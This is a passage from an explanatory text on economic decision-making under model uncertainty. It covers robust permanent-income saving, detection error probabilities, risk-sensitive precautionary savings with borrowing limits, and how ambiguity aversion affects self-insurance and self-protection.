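Suppose β is 0.95, σ is −0.033, and the consumer's resources could sustain a constant consumption one unit below bliss. She would consume that amount if she trusted her model, but because she doubts it, she initially consumes 0.40 less. Under the approximating model, her expected shortfall from bliss then shrinks by 2.1% a period, and after about 16 periods her expected consumption exceeds the constant level. The variance α² is 0.0445 under this plan, and she spends 7.0% of any extra wealth, compared with 5% if she trusted her model. A consumer who trusted the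 model and had a discount factor of 0.970 would behave identically.

Both theorems rely on quadratic utility, and the exact equivalence fails for other utility functions.

### The breakdown point

The consumer's doubt cannot grow without limit. The worst-case shortfall grows by a factor of ζ each period, and its square by ζ². If β̂ζ² reaches 1, the discounted sum of these squares becomes infinite. The penalty no longer restrains the opponent, and the consumer's problem has no solution. This happens at

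σ = −(1 − β)²/α² = −0.0025/0.022725 ≈ −0.110,

where ζ equals R and β̂ equals β². At this point the shortfall she fears is growing as fast as money in the bank.

| σ | Matching discount factor β̂ | Worst-case persistence ζ | Feared shortfall after 20 periods, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9500 | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| −0.033 | 0.9357 | 1.0152 | 1.35 |
| −0.066 | 0.9215 | 1.0309 | 1.84 |
| −0.099 | 0.9072 | 1.0471 | 2.51 |
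| −0.110 (breakdown) | 0.9025 | 1.0526 | 2.79 |

The breakdown point depends on how volatile income is. If every income shock were twice as large, α² would be four times as large and the breakdown point would be about −0.028. It is a limit on what the model can represent, and is little evidence of how much real people might doubt their forecasts.

### Why the worst case is slow

Every shift adds to the opponent's penalty, so he chooses the shifts that do the most damage relative to the penalty. A permanent-income consumer can deal with short-lived changes in income by saving or borrowing a little. She cannot do the same with a permanent fall, which lowers her consumption one for one. In the calibration, the opponent therefore shifts the permanent shock by ten times as many standard deviations as the transitory one, and the permanent shift accounts for 99% of his penalty.

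Bad news is also more persistent under the worst-case model. Under the approximating model, the shocks are independent from one period to the next. In the worst case, the shift in their mean is proportional to the current shortfall, so a bad shock today makes further bad shocks more likely.

We can see the same thing by splitting consumption's path by frequency, into slow and fast swings. With σ = −0.066, the worst-case model raises the discounted power of the slowest swings about sixfold and lowers that of the fastest by 1.5%. Hansen and Sargent explain that a permanent-income model is most vulnerable at the lowest frequencies because it is designed to smooth out the high ones. They show more generally that a robust decision-maker behaves as though she were risk averse across frequencies, preferring a rule that spreads her losses more evenly between slow and fast swings.

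This makes the model's pessimism more believable. A household can learn fairly quickly how much its income varies from month to month, but it may need decades to learn whether its trade is in slow decline. *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2020), a later paper, also emphasizes persistence. Its investor especially fears that periods of low growth will last and that periods of high growth will not.

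### How much doubt is reasonable?

The value of σ is hard to interpret by itself because it enters the formulas above only through the product σα², and α² changes if we measure consumption in cents instead of dollars. Hansen and Sargent propose judging a consumer's doubt by how hard it would be to distinguish her worst-case model from the approximating model.

The detection error probability measures how often an analyst would pick the wrong model if he used a sample of data to choose between the approximating model and the worst-case model. He picks the model under which the data are more likely. The detection error probability is the average of his chance of error when the approximating model is true and his chance of error when the worst-case model is true. It is 0.5 if the models are the same, because he is only guessing, and it falls towards zero as they differ more.

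QuantEcon calculated this probability for σ = −0.066 by simulating 10,000 samples from each model.

| Observations | Detection error probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 0.33 |
| 80 | 0.15 |
| 160 | 0.02 |

With 40 observations, an analyst trying to tell whether the worst-case model generated the data would be wrong a third of the time, so it makes sense for the consumer to guard against that model. With 160, the analyst would hardly ever be wrong, and the same caution would be hard to justify. If people decide how much to doubt their model this way, they should save less to guard against the worst case as they gather data, at least while the economy is stable enough for old data to be useful.

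A common cutoff for the detection-error probability is 0.2. With 40 observations, this cutoff rules out almost nothing in this calibration, because the probability is still 0.203 just short of the breakdown point. That result depends on the calibration and the sample size. The simulations also start at the bliss point, where the worst-case drift is zero. The drift grows with the shortfall from bliss, so an analyst could tell the models apart sooner if the consumer started well below it.

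### Different doubts, identical behaviour

QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* applies the first theorem to a Bewley economy, in which many consumers face separate income shocks and can trade only a safe bond with one another. The consumers have different degrees of doubt, and each has the discount factor β̂(σ) that offsets that doubt.

All the consumers follow the same consumption rule. The interest rate stays at 1/β however doubt is distributed among them, and the spread of consumption across the population grows just as it would if everyone trusted the model. When people differ in patience and face the same interest rate, the most patient ordinarily end up with all the wealth. Here they do not, because each consumer's doubt offsets her impatience in every period.

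QuantEcon checked this by solving the problem separately for consumers with σ of 0, −0.033, −0.066 and −0.099. The four rules agreed to at least eleven decimal places. In a simulated population of 20,000, the correlation between σ and consumption was −0.0002. But the consumer who trusts the model (σ = 0) expects her consumption to stay where it is, while the most doubtful (σ = −0.099) plans for her shortfall to grow by almost 5% a period.

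The result holds only if doubt and patience are precisely matched. When QuantEcon moved the discount factors by 1% in either direction, at least one coefficient in each doubting consumer's rule changed by 0.26 or more, a large change given benchmark coefficients of 0.05 on wealth and 1 on permanent income. There is no reason to expect such a precise match in real people. The model shows that an economist who sees everyone's consumption and wealth still cannot infer how much people doubt their forecasts. It does not rule out that doubt affects an economy, and *Robust Permanent Income* (Nie, Luo and Young, 2015) finds in a different model that doubt lowers the equilibrium interest rate.

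### The US estimates

Hansen and colleagues fitted their model to quarterly US data on consumption and investment from 1970 to 1996. They estimated it with σ = 0 because, by the first theorem, a whole family of doubting consumers would fit the data equally well. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* reproduces the main estimates. The quarterly discount factor is 0.9971, which implies a real interest rate of 2.5% a year after allowing for growth. Consumers in the model form habits, so those who have consumed a lot in the past need more now to be equally satisfied. The data strongly reject a version without habits.

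Income again has a persistent part and a transitory part. A shock to the persistent part builds up for a while and then fades by only about 0.2% a quarter, so it is close to permanent. Without habits, these estimates imply that a persistent shock would change consumption by about twice its first-quarter effect on income, and a transitory shock by about 2% of its first-quarter effect. This income process would give an opponent ample scope to exploit slow changes.

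Hansen and Sargent illustrated the second theorem with a simplified version of the estimates that leaves out habits. If the consumer does not doubt her model and her discount factor is 0.9971, expected consumption is flat. They introduced doubt by setting σ to −0.0000002, a value that is small only because of the units of consumption. The expected shortfall then shrinks by 0.24% a quarter, so consumption drifts upward, and the consumer responds 84% more strongly to an income shock. Raising the discount factor to 0.9995 without introducing doubt gives exactly the same behaviour, so this amount of doubt has the same effect on saving as cutting her annual discount rate from about 1.2% to 0.2%.

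The stronger response to shocks is a problem for the model because US consumption already responds less to unexpected income changes than the ordinary permanent-income model predicts. Luo and Young (2016), in *Induced uncertainty, market price of risk, and the dynamics of consumption*, point out that robustness alone widens this gap, and that the original model needed habits to avoid it. The data therefore do not directly support doubt as a cause of saving, but they do not rule it out.

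### What asset prices can add

Asset prices can separate doubt from patience because they depend on how people value risky payoffs, whereas saving in this model depends only on how the consumer values a sure payoff. The trusting consumer of the first theorem will give up β units today for one unit next period. The doubting consumer is less patient but expects the extra unit to be worth more to her, so she will give up β̂ζ units. Since β̂ζ = β, the two save the same amount.

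The doubting consumer and her twin value risky assets differently because she puts more weight on outcomes in which her income turns out badly. She will pay more than her twin for an asset that does well in those outcomes, and less for a share that does badly in them. If such consumers set prices, shares must offer a higher average return for them to buy.

Economists measure this reward with the market price of risk, which is the highest extra return that any asset offers per unit of standard deviation. QuantEcon shows that doubt about the model adds roughly v, the size of the opponent's shift, to this price. In the β = 0.95 example, with σ = −0.066 and consumption one unit below bliss, v is 0.205 and doubt adds about 0.21. A shift of that size is hard to detect in a short sample, so modest doubt about the model can look like strong risk aversion in financial markets. This is an attractive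 explanation for the large premium that shares have earned over safe assets.

However, the amount of doubt an economist infers from asset prices depends partly on the assumed level of the bliss point. The opponent's shift is proportional to the shortfall from bliss, so a shortfall of two units would double v. Consumption and investment data cannot identify the bliss point because its level has no effect on saving in the benchmark plan. Hansen and colleagues therefore had to choose a value, and they set it at 32.

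A consumer who trusts her model completely would produce the same prices if she had risk-sensitive preferences, which add to the risk aversion that comes from the curvature of her utility. Hansen and Sargent show that she follows the same decision rule as the doubting consumer, and she also values risky payoffs the same way. Prices can therefore help to separate doubt from patience, but not from this extra risk aversion. Detection error probabilities help somewhat, since we can use them to judge whether the doubt needed to explain the prices would be reasonable given the data people have.

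### Hidden states and limited attention

So far the consumer has observed the current state and doubted only what would happen next. Often she cannot observe all of the current state. When her pay rises, for example, she may be unable to tell whether the rise is permanent. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* (Hansen, Sargent and Wang, 2002) extends the model to an economy in which part of the current state is hidden. It computes market prices of risk in that economy and compares them with those in an economy where people observe the whole state, using detection error probabilities to limit the amount of doubt.

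In Luo and Young's model, the consumer could in principle learn her total resources, but her attention is limited, so she receives only noisy signals about them. She corrects her estimate by a fraction of each surprise. If she corrects by a tenth each period and the interest rate is 1%, changes in her estimate have about 22% more variance than changes in the resources themselves. Luo and Young (2014) note in an earlier version, *Induced Uncertainty, Market Price of Risk, and the Dynamics of Consumption*, that their framework includes the hidden-state model as a special case.

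The consumer can now doubt two things, with opposite effects on saving. If she distrusts her model of the shocks to her estimated resources, she saves more, because she fears spending freely for a while and then learning that she was poorer than she thought. If she distrusts the fraction by which she corrects her estimate, she raises that fraction and responds more to each new signal. That leaves her less uncertain about her resources, so she needs less precautionary saving. Luo and Young find that the first effect is stronger, so doubt still raises saving overall.

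## Borrowing limits, persistent income and market interest rates

The permanent-income consumer can borrow as much as she likes at the rate she earns on her savings. Many real households cannot, and a borrowing limit gives them a reason to save, even with quadratic utility. Suppose a consumer with quadratic utility earns 10 this year, either 5 or 15 next year with equal odds, and 10 the year after. The interest rate is zero and she does not discount the future. If she can borrow, she saves nothing this year, because if she earns 5 next year she can borrow 2.5 and consume 7.5 in each of the remaining years. If she cannot borrow, she saves 0.71 now, because if she earns 5 she will have only that and her savings to spend next year.

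Ma and colleagues derive what doubt adds to this motive. In their model, many households face individual income shocks that they can neither insure against nor borrow to cover. The households' utility functions have the usual curved shapes, such as the logarithm or the square root.

### Saving when the future is valued cautiously

A household starts each period with wealth a, consumes an amount c no larger than a, and earns a gross return R on the rest. Its wealth next period is R(a − c) plus its labour income. It ranks plans by

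V = u(c) − (β/γ) log E exp(−γV′),

where V is lifetime utility from now on, V′ is lifetime utility from next period on, and β is the discount factor. The parameter γ is risk sensitivity, or 1/θ in the earlier notation, so γ = 0 means expected utility. As γ grows without limit, the household comes to consider only the worst possible V′.

The size of γ is easy to misjudge. With logarithmic utility and an annual discount factor of 0.96, γ = 1 corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 26 in the standard Epstein–Zin model, which separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to timing. Most economists would consider 26 very high.

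The best plan satisfies

u′(c) = max{ βR E[f u′(c′)], u′(a) }, with f = exp(−γV′) / E exp(−γV′).

The factor f gives the worst-case model by tilting the probabilities of next period's outcomes towards those with low lifetime utility. If the household saves, the utility it gives up today from the last unit saved equals the discounted utility it expects from that unit tomorrow under the tilted probabilities. The u′(a) term covers the case where the household spends everything because even the first unit is worth more consumed than saved.

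Unlike the quadratic model, this model has no breakdown point. As long as βR is below 1, the household's problem has a solution however large γ is. If absolute risk aversion also falls toward zero as wealth rises, as it does with logarithmic utility, long-run wealth has a ceiling that does not depend on γ. An extremely doubtful household plans as though it will earn the lowest possible income in every future period, but it is still impatient, so it runs down a large fortune.

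### Independent income

In a two-period model, the tilt always raises saving. Ma and colleagues add firms that use the savings as capital. Suppose capital earns a third of output and wears out completely in use, β is 0.9, utility is logarithmic, and each household's labour productivity next period is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal odds. Households with γ = 0 save 25.2% of their initial wealth, and households with γ = 1 save 27.3%. Firms gain less from each additional unit of capital, so the higher saving lowers its return. If initial wealth is 0.7, the net return falls from 5.9% to 0.5%.

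The result carries over to an infinite horizon if each period's income is independent of the last. The proof compares two households with the same wealth but different γ, and works backwards from a final period in which both consume everything. An extra unit of wealth is then worth the same to both. Now suppose that, with some number of periods left, it is worth at least as much to the more doubtful household at every level of wealth. With one more period to go, two things follow:

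- The more doubtful household puts relatively more weight on outcomes that leave it poor. The ratio of its weights to the other household's is proportional to exp(−(γ₂v₂ − γ₁v₁)), where v₁ and v₂ are their lifetime utilities. The difference γ₂v₂ − γ₁v₁ rises with wealth, since its slope is γ₂(v₂′ − v₁′) + (γ₂ − γ₁)v₁′ and neither term is negative.
- An extra unit of wealth is worth most in those same poor outcomes, because utility is concave.

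So the more doubtful household expects more from each unit saved and saves at least as much as the less doubtful one. Since it consumes no more today, an extra unit of wealth today is again worth at least as much to it, and the argument repeats for one more period.

When income draws are independent over time, next period's outcomes differ only in the household's wealth. A low draw leaves the household poorer but does not change its future income prospects, so the outcomes it fears most are also those in which it most needs savings.

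To extend their analysis from one household to the whole economy, Ma and colleagues give two populations identical income draws. The more doubtful population is always at least as wealthy as the other. At the old interest rate, its savings exceed the capital firms want, so the rate must fall. The model may have more than one equilibrium rate, but the lowest and the highest both fall. The rate did not change in QuantEcon's Bewley economy, but only because each consumer's impatience exactly offset her doubt.

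### More doubt, no saving

Income is often persistent, so a bad year is also bad news about later years. One might expect this to strengthen the effect of doubt, but it can reverse it. Ma and colleagues demonstrate this with a household that lives for three periods. Its utility is √c, β is 3/4 and savings earn no interest. It starts with cash of about 2.08 and then faces the following incomes:

- In the middle period it earns 1 or 25/16, with equal odds.
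- In the last period it earns 1 with a chance of one in four, whatever happened before. Otherwise it earns 9 if its middle income was low and 81 if it was high.

The household never carries savings from the middle period to the last, because its last income is likely to be much higher. A unit saved in the first period is therefore worth the marginal utility of middle-period income, which is 0.5 in the low state and 0.4 in the high state. After discounting, the first unit saved is worth 3/4 × (0.4 + 0.1p), where p is the tilted probability of the low state. Saving it means giving up first-period consumption worth u′(2.08), or 0.3469, so the household saves only if p is above 0.625.

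The odds on the low state, p/(1 − p), equal exp(γ × gap), where the gap is lifetime utility in the high state minus lifetime utility in the low state.

| γ | Gap between the states | Weight p on the low state | Value of first unit saved (cost 0.3469) | Saves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.625 | 0.500 | 0.3375 | No |
| log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.843 | 0.642 | 0.3482 | Yes |
| log 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.446 | 0.620 | 0.3465 | No |
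| log 8 ≈ 2.08 | 0.267 | 0.635 | 0.3476 | Yes |

Raising γ from log 2 to log 3 would increase the odds on the low state by 41% if the gap stayed at 0.843. But the gap shrinks, which lowers the odds by 35%. The net effect is a 9% fall in the odds, which is enough to end saving.

The gap shrinks because most of the high state's appeal is the chance of earning 81, and a doubtful household largely discounts that chance. In the high state, the last period is worth 7 units of utility to an expected-utility household, but only 2.98 to a doubtful household if γ is log 2 and 2.26 if γ is log 3. In the low state, the value falls only from 2.5 to 2.19 and then to 2. The worst last-period income is 1 in both states, so as doubt grows, the household sees the two futures as more alike and moves some weight to the high state, where a unit of savings is worth less.

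If both states led to the same last-period incomes, the gap would stay at 0.25 and more doubt would always raise p.

The reversal is small. With γ = log 2, the household saves about 0.005, or 0.25% of its cash. Saving is positive for γ between about 0.19 and 0.97, zero between about 0.97 and 1.81, and positive again above that.

### Which comparisons survive

The example contradicts a published result. Bommier and Le Grand (2019), in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*, state that greater risk aversion unambiguously raises saving, even with borrowing limits, if income is "stochastically monotone", meaning that higher income today shifts the whole distribution of future income upwards. They assume monotone recursive preferences. Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, had shown that this class includes risk-sensitive preferences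 but excludes several Epstein–Zin models.

In the three-period example, the rules that govern income differ from period to period, so Ma and colleagues also construct an infinite-horizon economy with five income levels, from 64 to 169, that meets all the assumptions of the 2019 proposition. At a fixed interest rate of about 2.8%, total saving is positive when γ is log 4 and zero when γ is log 16. They then add firms and prove that the market interest rate can rise with doubt. The rise is tiny, about 0.02 percentage points if firms use very little capital.

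In another example from Ma and colleagues, saving falls three times as γ increases, by about 25%, 18% and 15% from peak to trough. Even at γ = 100,000, saving is slightly below a peak it reached before γ was 1. These percentages exaggerate the effect, because the household has wealth of about 3.63 and saves less than 0.0001 of it. Ma and colleagues designed these examples to disprove a general claim, and they do not estimate how often reversals would occur with realistic incomes.

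Much of the proposition still holds when income is stochastically monotone. There are two thresholds for γ, and greater doubt is guaranteed to raise saving and lower interest rates unless both values of γ being compared lie between them. Near expected utility, a little doubt barely changes how the household values future states, so the direct effect of the tilt dominates. At very high γ, the household plans for the lowest income whatever its current state, so its current income hardly affects what it fears.

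Expected utility is the case γ = 0, which is always below the low threshold. Any household that saves something under expected utility therefore saves strictly more with any positive γ, and market interest rates are strictly lower. So doubt raises saving in this setting, but more doubt does not always raise it further.

Even the comparison with expected utility can fail if income is not stochastically monotone. Ma and colleagues give an example with incomes of 81, about 86 and 100. A household earning 81 has a 90% chance of earning 100 next period, while one earning 86 has a 90% chance of staying there. The middle income therefore has the worst prospects. A household earning 100 will most likely drop to 81 or 86. It saves if it maximises expected utility. If γ is 4, it saves nothing, because it puts more weight on ending up with 86, where it would need its savings less than with 81. Doubt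 lowered saving for the same reason in the two-period example with a sure income of 80.

### Doubt is no longer equivalent to patience

In the quadratic model, a single change in the discount factor reproduces the effect of doubt exactly. Ma and colleagues show that this fails with logarithmic utility. In their example, a household lives for two periods, β is 1/2, γ is 1, savings earn no interest, and next period's income is 1 or 2 with equal odds. Its best level of saving s satisfies

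1/(a − s) = β E(s + z)⁻² / E(s + z)⁻¹,

where a is initial wealth and z is next period's income. A household that trusts its model and has discount factor β′ chooses s so that 1/(a − s) = β′ E(s + z)⁻¹. The two save the same amount if

β′ = β E(s + z)⁻² / [E(s + z)⁻¹]².

With initial wealth of 73/13, about 5.6, the doubtful household saves 1. The averages are then E(s + z)⁻¹ = 5/12 and E(s + z)⁻² = 13/72, so the trusting household's discount factor β′ is 13/25, or 0.52. With initial wealth of 218/25, about 8.7, the doubtful household saves 2, the averages are 7/24 and 25/288, and β′ is 25/49, or about 0.51. If the trusting household kept its discount factor of 0.52 at the higher wealth, it would save 2.04 instead of 2.

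The matching discount factor is closer to 1/2 at the higher wealth because the same income shock is a smaller share of what the household will have available to spend. Doubt therefore affects a poorer saver more than a richer one, unlike a uniform increase in patience. An economist could in principle use this difference to separate doubt from patience with data on saving alone, but this would be hard because the two discount factors differ by only 0.01 and the calculation assumes that she already knows the shape of the utility function.

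### Learning instead of guarding against the worst

A household that does not know how its income will evolve could also give each candidate model a probability, update those probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and maximise expected utility. In *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics*, Ma and Zhang (2026) study such a household and contrast their approach with models of ambiguity aversion.

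Their household is unsure how long expansions and recessions last. It considers two models, with these monthly probabilities:

| | Expansion continues | Recession continues | Average length of expansion | Average length of recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent model (true) | 0.9855 | 0.9032 | 69 months | 10 months |
| Unstable model | 0.80 | 0.70 | 5 months | 3 months |

Ma and Zhang estimated the persistent model from US recession dates between 1947 and 2026, and chose the unstable model as a contrast. The household has a relative risk aversion of 2, discounts the future by 5% a year, and keeps 40% of its savings in a risky asset.

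During an expansion, the household consumes less at every level of wealth than it would if it knew the true model, because it fears that the expansion will soon end. During a recession, a poor household consumes slightly more, since the unstable model also implies a quicker recovery, while a richer household consumes less.

In simulations of 50,000 households, average consumption in the first period is 12.4% or 17.2% lower than under full information, depending on the initial beliefs. The gap narrows as the households learn. Eventually they consume more than fully informed households, because they still have the wealth they built up while unsure. Their consumption is more volatile at first, when each new observation can change their beliefs a lot, but less volatile in the long run, when their larger buffers absorb income shocks.

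The size of the initial fall depends heavily on the calibration. The persistent part of income is 1.85 in an expansion and 0.017 in a recession, so labour income nearly disappears in every recession. The unstable model differs from the true one in the length of its phases, and it also implies that the economy is in recession 40% of the time instead of 13%, which makes average income about 31% lower. As in the two-period maxmin example, much of the extra saving probably comes from expecting to earn less.

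The unstable model is also easy to reject. A household that initially considers the two models equally likely and then sees twelve more months of expansion gives the persistent model a probability of 92%. Anyone familiar with the postwar record would give the unstable model very little weight.

Learning and aversion to doubt therefore imply extra saving at different times. A Bayesian household weights each model by how well it fits the data, so its extra caution fades as evidence accumulates. The household in Ma and colleagues' economy gives more weight to outcomes that would hurt it more, and more data does not reduce its caution because γ is fixed. A Bayesian household can also be too optimistic. If the unstable model were true, a household that gave some weight to the persistent model would save too little during expansions until it learned which model was true.

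## Making losses smaller versus making them less likely

Savings help with almost any kind of bad luck, but people also spend money to protect themselves against particular dangers. Economists call it self-insurance to install sprinklers that limit the damage from a fire, and self-protection to replace old wiring so that a fire is less likely. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced both terms in 1972, and *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, still uses them. An ordinary insurance policy works like self-insurance, since the buyer pays a premium to make a possible loss smaller.

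Self-insurance resembles saving because it moves wealth to a situation where the person needs it more. Self-protection does not, since a homeowner who replaces the wiring and has a fire anyway is poorer than if she had left the wiring alone. Greater risk aversion therefore always increases self-insurance but may increase or reduce self-protection, as Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985. Ambiguity aversion also raises self-insurance more reliably than self-protection, though for a different reason.

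### The distorted loss probability

Consider a homeowner with wealth of 100 who may lose 50 in a fire. Her utility is logarithmic. The chance of a fire, p, is either 0.1 or 0.3, and she gives the two values equal weight. She follows the smooth model with φ(z) = −exp(−10z), so her ambiguity aversion is constant. For a given p, her expected utility is

U(p) = (1 − p) ln 100 + p ln 50,

which is 4.536 if p is 0.1 and 4.397 if p is 0.3.

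Suppose she can add a small amount x to her wealth after a fire by paying m, which she pays whether or not there is a fire. For a given p, this changes her expected utility by

x p u′(50) − m [p u′(50) + (1 − p) u′(100)].

She multiplies this change by φ′(U(p)), the slope of φ at that expected utility, and averages over the two values of p. The most she will pay is the m that makes this average zero. Alary and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion affects the answer only through a distorted loss probability,

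p̂ = E[p φ′(U(p))] / E[φ′(U(p))],

where E averages over the candidate values of p. Her willingness to pay for each unit of extra wealth is then

m/x = p̂ u′(50) / [p̂ u′(50) + (1 − p̂) u′(100)].

She acts as though the chance of a fire were p̂. φ is four times as steep at 4.397 as at 4.536, so the weight on p = 0.3 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Her distorted probability p̂ is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, compared with an average of 0.20. Marginal utility is 0.02 after a fire and 0.01 otherwise, so she will pay up to 0.41 for one more unit of wealth after a fire. If she were neutral towards ambiguity, she would pay up to 0.33.

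To get general results, Alary and colleagues assume that the ambiguity concerns the probability of only one state. The homeowner may not know the chance of a fire, but she must know the odds of each possible level of her wealth if there is no fire. With only two possible outcomes, this assumption always holds.

With more than two outcomes, ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance only if the state it covers is worse than the alternative. Suppose that without a fire she would have either 100 or 40, with equal odds, and that she values this gamble as much as a sure 63.2. If she would have 70 after a fire, perhaps because she already has a generous policy, a higher chance of fire raises her expected utility. Ambiguity aversion then lowers p̂, so she will pay less to increase the wealth she would have after a fire.

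### Insurance cover and deductibles

Alary and colleagues prove that ambiguity aversion raises the amount of self-insurance people choose under the same condition as it raises their willingness to pay. Suppose an insurer charges the homeowner 0.25 per unit of cover. If she were neutral towards ambiguity, she would cover 26.7 of the possible loss of 50, but with the φ above she covers 35.0. More cover brings her two outcomes closer together, so the true value of p matters less to her. At 35.0, her distorted probability has fallen from 0.26 to 0.22.

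In this example, the homeowner bears 15.0 of the loss herself, compared with 23.3 if she were neutral to ambiguity. When losses vary in size, how the policy splits each loss between her and the insurer also matters. Kenneth Arrow showed that, if the premium is proportional to the expected payout, the best policy has a fixed deductible and pays everything above it. Alary and colleagues find that this remains true under ambiguity aversion if people are unsure only about the chance of having a loss, and know how likely each size of loss would be if one occurred. Ambiguity aversion makes the best deductible smaller.

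If the probability of a large loss is uncertain, a fixed deductible may no longer be best. In an example from Alary and colleagues, a person with wealth of 3 may lose 0, 1 or 2. The probability of losing 2 is zero under one possible distribution and one half under the other. The best policy pays 0.41 for a loss of 1 and 1.63 for a loss of 2, so she ends up better off after the larger loss than after the smaller one.

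### Why pessimism can reduce self-protection

Now suppose the homeowner can lower the chance of a fire by one percentage point, whether that chance is 0.1 or 0.3. The cut prevents the same number of fires in both cases and raises her expected utility by 0.01 × (ln 100 − ln 50), or 0.0069. Putting more weight on p = 0.3 does not change that benefit, so a greater fear of fire does not give her a reason to pay more for the cut.

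She loses more expected utility from each unit she pays when she acts on a higher probability of fire. She pays whether or not there is a fire, and a unit is worth twice as much utility to her if a fire has left her with only 50. When the probability she acts on rises from 0.20 to 0.26, the expected utility she loses per unit rises from 0.0120 to 0.0126, so the most she will pay for the one-point cut falls from 0.58 to 0.55. Under maxmin, she would act on a probability of 0.30 and pay up to 0.46 for a unit of self-insurance, but only 0.53 for the one-point cut.

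Ambiguity lowers her willingness to pay for self-protection only if an extra unit of money is worth more to her after a fire than it is, on average, without one. Alary and colleagues express this condition using a "precautionary equivalent", the sure wealth at which marginal utility equals its average across the states without a fire. If she would have 100 or 40 without a fire, the precautionary equivalent is 57.1. If a fire would leave her with 50, the ambiguity makes her pay less. If it would leave her with 60, she is still worse off after a fire, because she values the gamble between 100 and 40 at 63.2. But an extra unit of money is now worth slightly less after a fire than otherwise, so pessimism reduces the utility she expects to lose by paying, and she pays more.

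### When self-protection also reduces ambiguity

The benefit of self-protection often depends on how likely the loss was to begin with. Replacing a faulty heater might lower the chance of a fire by one percentage point however bad the wiring is, but a smoke-free house rule might prevent a fixed share of fires, so it lowers a high probability by more than a low one. A burglar alarm might deter amateurs but not professionals, in which case it helps least where burglary is most common.

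The table compares three measures that each lower the average probability by one point. An ambiguity-neutral person would pay up to 0.58 for any of them.

| Effect of the measure | If p was 0.1 | If p was 0.3 | Most the ambiguity-averse person will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 0.090 | 0.290 | 0.55 |
| Proportional cuts | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.72 |
| Larger cut in the low probability | 0.085 | 0.295 | 0.39 |

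The proportional measure brings the two probabilities closer together. Most of its benefit comes when p is 0.3, the case she worries about most. If a measure lowers the high probability by about 1.08 points and the low one by about 0.92, that small difference is enough to cancel the extra cost of paying, and ambiguity aversion does not change what she will pay.

Similar differences appear in the amount she chooses to spend. Suppose spending e lowers both probabilities by 2√e percentage points. She spends 0.31, while an ambiguity-neutral person spends 0.34. If the same money instead lowers both probabilities by the same proportion, with the same effect on their average, she spends 0.52.

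The proportional case explains an apparent disagreement between Snow and Alary and colleagues. In *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, Snow (2011) studied a person facing one possible loss and found that greater ambiguity aversion raises both self-insurance and self-protection. As Alary and colleagues point out, Snow assumed that effort reduces every candidate probability by the same proportion. They find that greater ambiguity aversion lowers self-protection if effort instead reduces the probabilities by the same amount or spreads them further apart.

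Snow's result has a short proof. Part of the cost of extra spending is the same for every candidate loss probability, and the rest of its effect on expected utility is proportional to that probability. An ambiguity-neutral person stops spending more when the proportional part, on average, just covers the common cost, so the proportional part must be positive. It is therefore larger when the loss probability is higher, and a person who gives more weight to the higher probabilities wants to spend more. *Comparative ambiguity aversion and downside ambiguity aversion* notes that Snow's results need not hold with more than two possible outcomes.

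### Paying before the danger arrives

Alary and colleagues assume that a person pays for prevention at the same time as she learns whether she has suffered the loss. In many cases she spends the money or effort years earlier. Berger gives the example of a young person who can exercise to reduce the chance or severity of a heart attack in old age. The effort uses up resources today, when their value to her does not depend on how likely the heart attack is, so ambiguity changes only the benefit of the effort.

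For self-insurance, Berger again finds that ambiguity aversion raises effort, provided the person is ambiguity prudent, meaning that her ambiguity aversion does not increase with expected utility. Suppose the homeowner has 100 this year and faces the same possible fire next year. An extra unit of wealth after the fire is worth 0.52 to her today, compared with 0.40 if she were ambiguity neutral.

Equal cuts in the loss probability are now worth the same to a neutral person and to anyone with constant ambiguity aversion, including a maxmin decision-maker. In the example, both will pay 0.69 for a one-point cut. Someone with strictly decreasing ambiguity aversion will pay more, because the timing effect described earlier makes next year's benefits count for more. The increase may be very small. It is 0.4% with φ(z) = −z^(−43.7), which has decreasing aversion but is about as curved as the exponential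 φ here.

If effort also brings the candidate probabilities closer together, ambiguity prudence is enough to guarantee more self-protection. Berger considers this narrowing natural in many situations and finds it less plausible that effort would increase ambiguity. In the example, the amount the homeowner will pay for a proportional cut rises from 0.69 to 0.90. This change is much larger than the timing effect, so how a measure affects the range of probabilities seems to matter more than whether ambiguity aversion is constant or decreasing.

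Berger's model does not let people choose how much to save, which affects its result for equal cuts. If the homeowner can save at zero interest, ambiguity aversion raises her saving from 7.9 to 9.6. She then has less to spend this year, so paying for self-protection is a greater sacrifice. Her savings also make the fire less harmful. The most she will pay for an equal one-point cut falls from 0.57 to 0.55, much as it did when she paid at the time of the loss. Someone who responds to ambiguity by building a reserve may therefore do less to prevent the loss.

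### Experiments

Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity*, ran auctions with 82 students at the University of York. Each student had £10 and might lose all of it. Some bid to reduce the loss to zero, and others to reduce its probability to zero. They knew the probability of the loss in half the rounds. In the others, they received an uncertain best estimate of it, an interval, or four possible values. The table shows the average bids, in pence, for known probabilities and for intervals with the same midpoint.

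| Chance of loss | Self-insurance, known | Self-insurance, interval | Self-protection, known | Self-protection, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 66 | 106 | 61 | 70 |
| 20% | 255 | 292 | 250 | 279 |
| 50% | 434 | 488 | 517 | 543 |
| 80% | 650 | 538 | 637 | 833 |

Bids were usually higher when the probability was ambiguous, but in most comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. The groups were small: among students given the probability as an interval, 15 bid for self-insurance and 12 for self-protection. The two purchases had exactly the same effect on a student's winnings. At a probability of 80%, ambiguity still appears to lower bids for self-insurance and raise them for self-protection, but much of that gap is probably due to chance.

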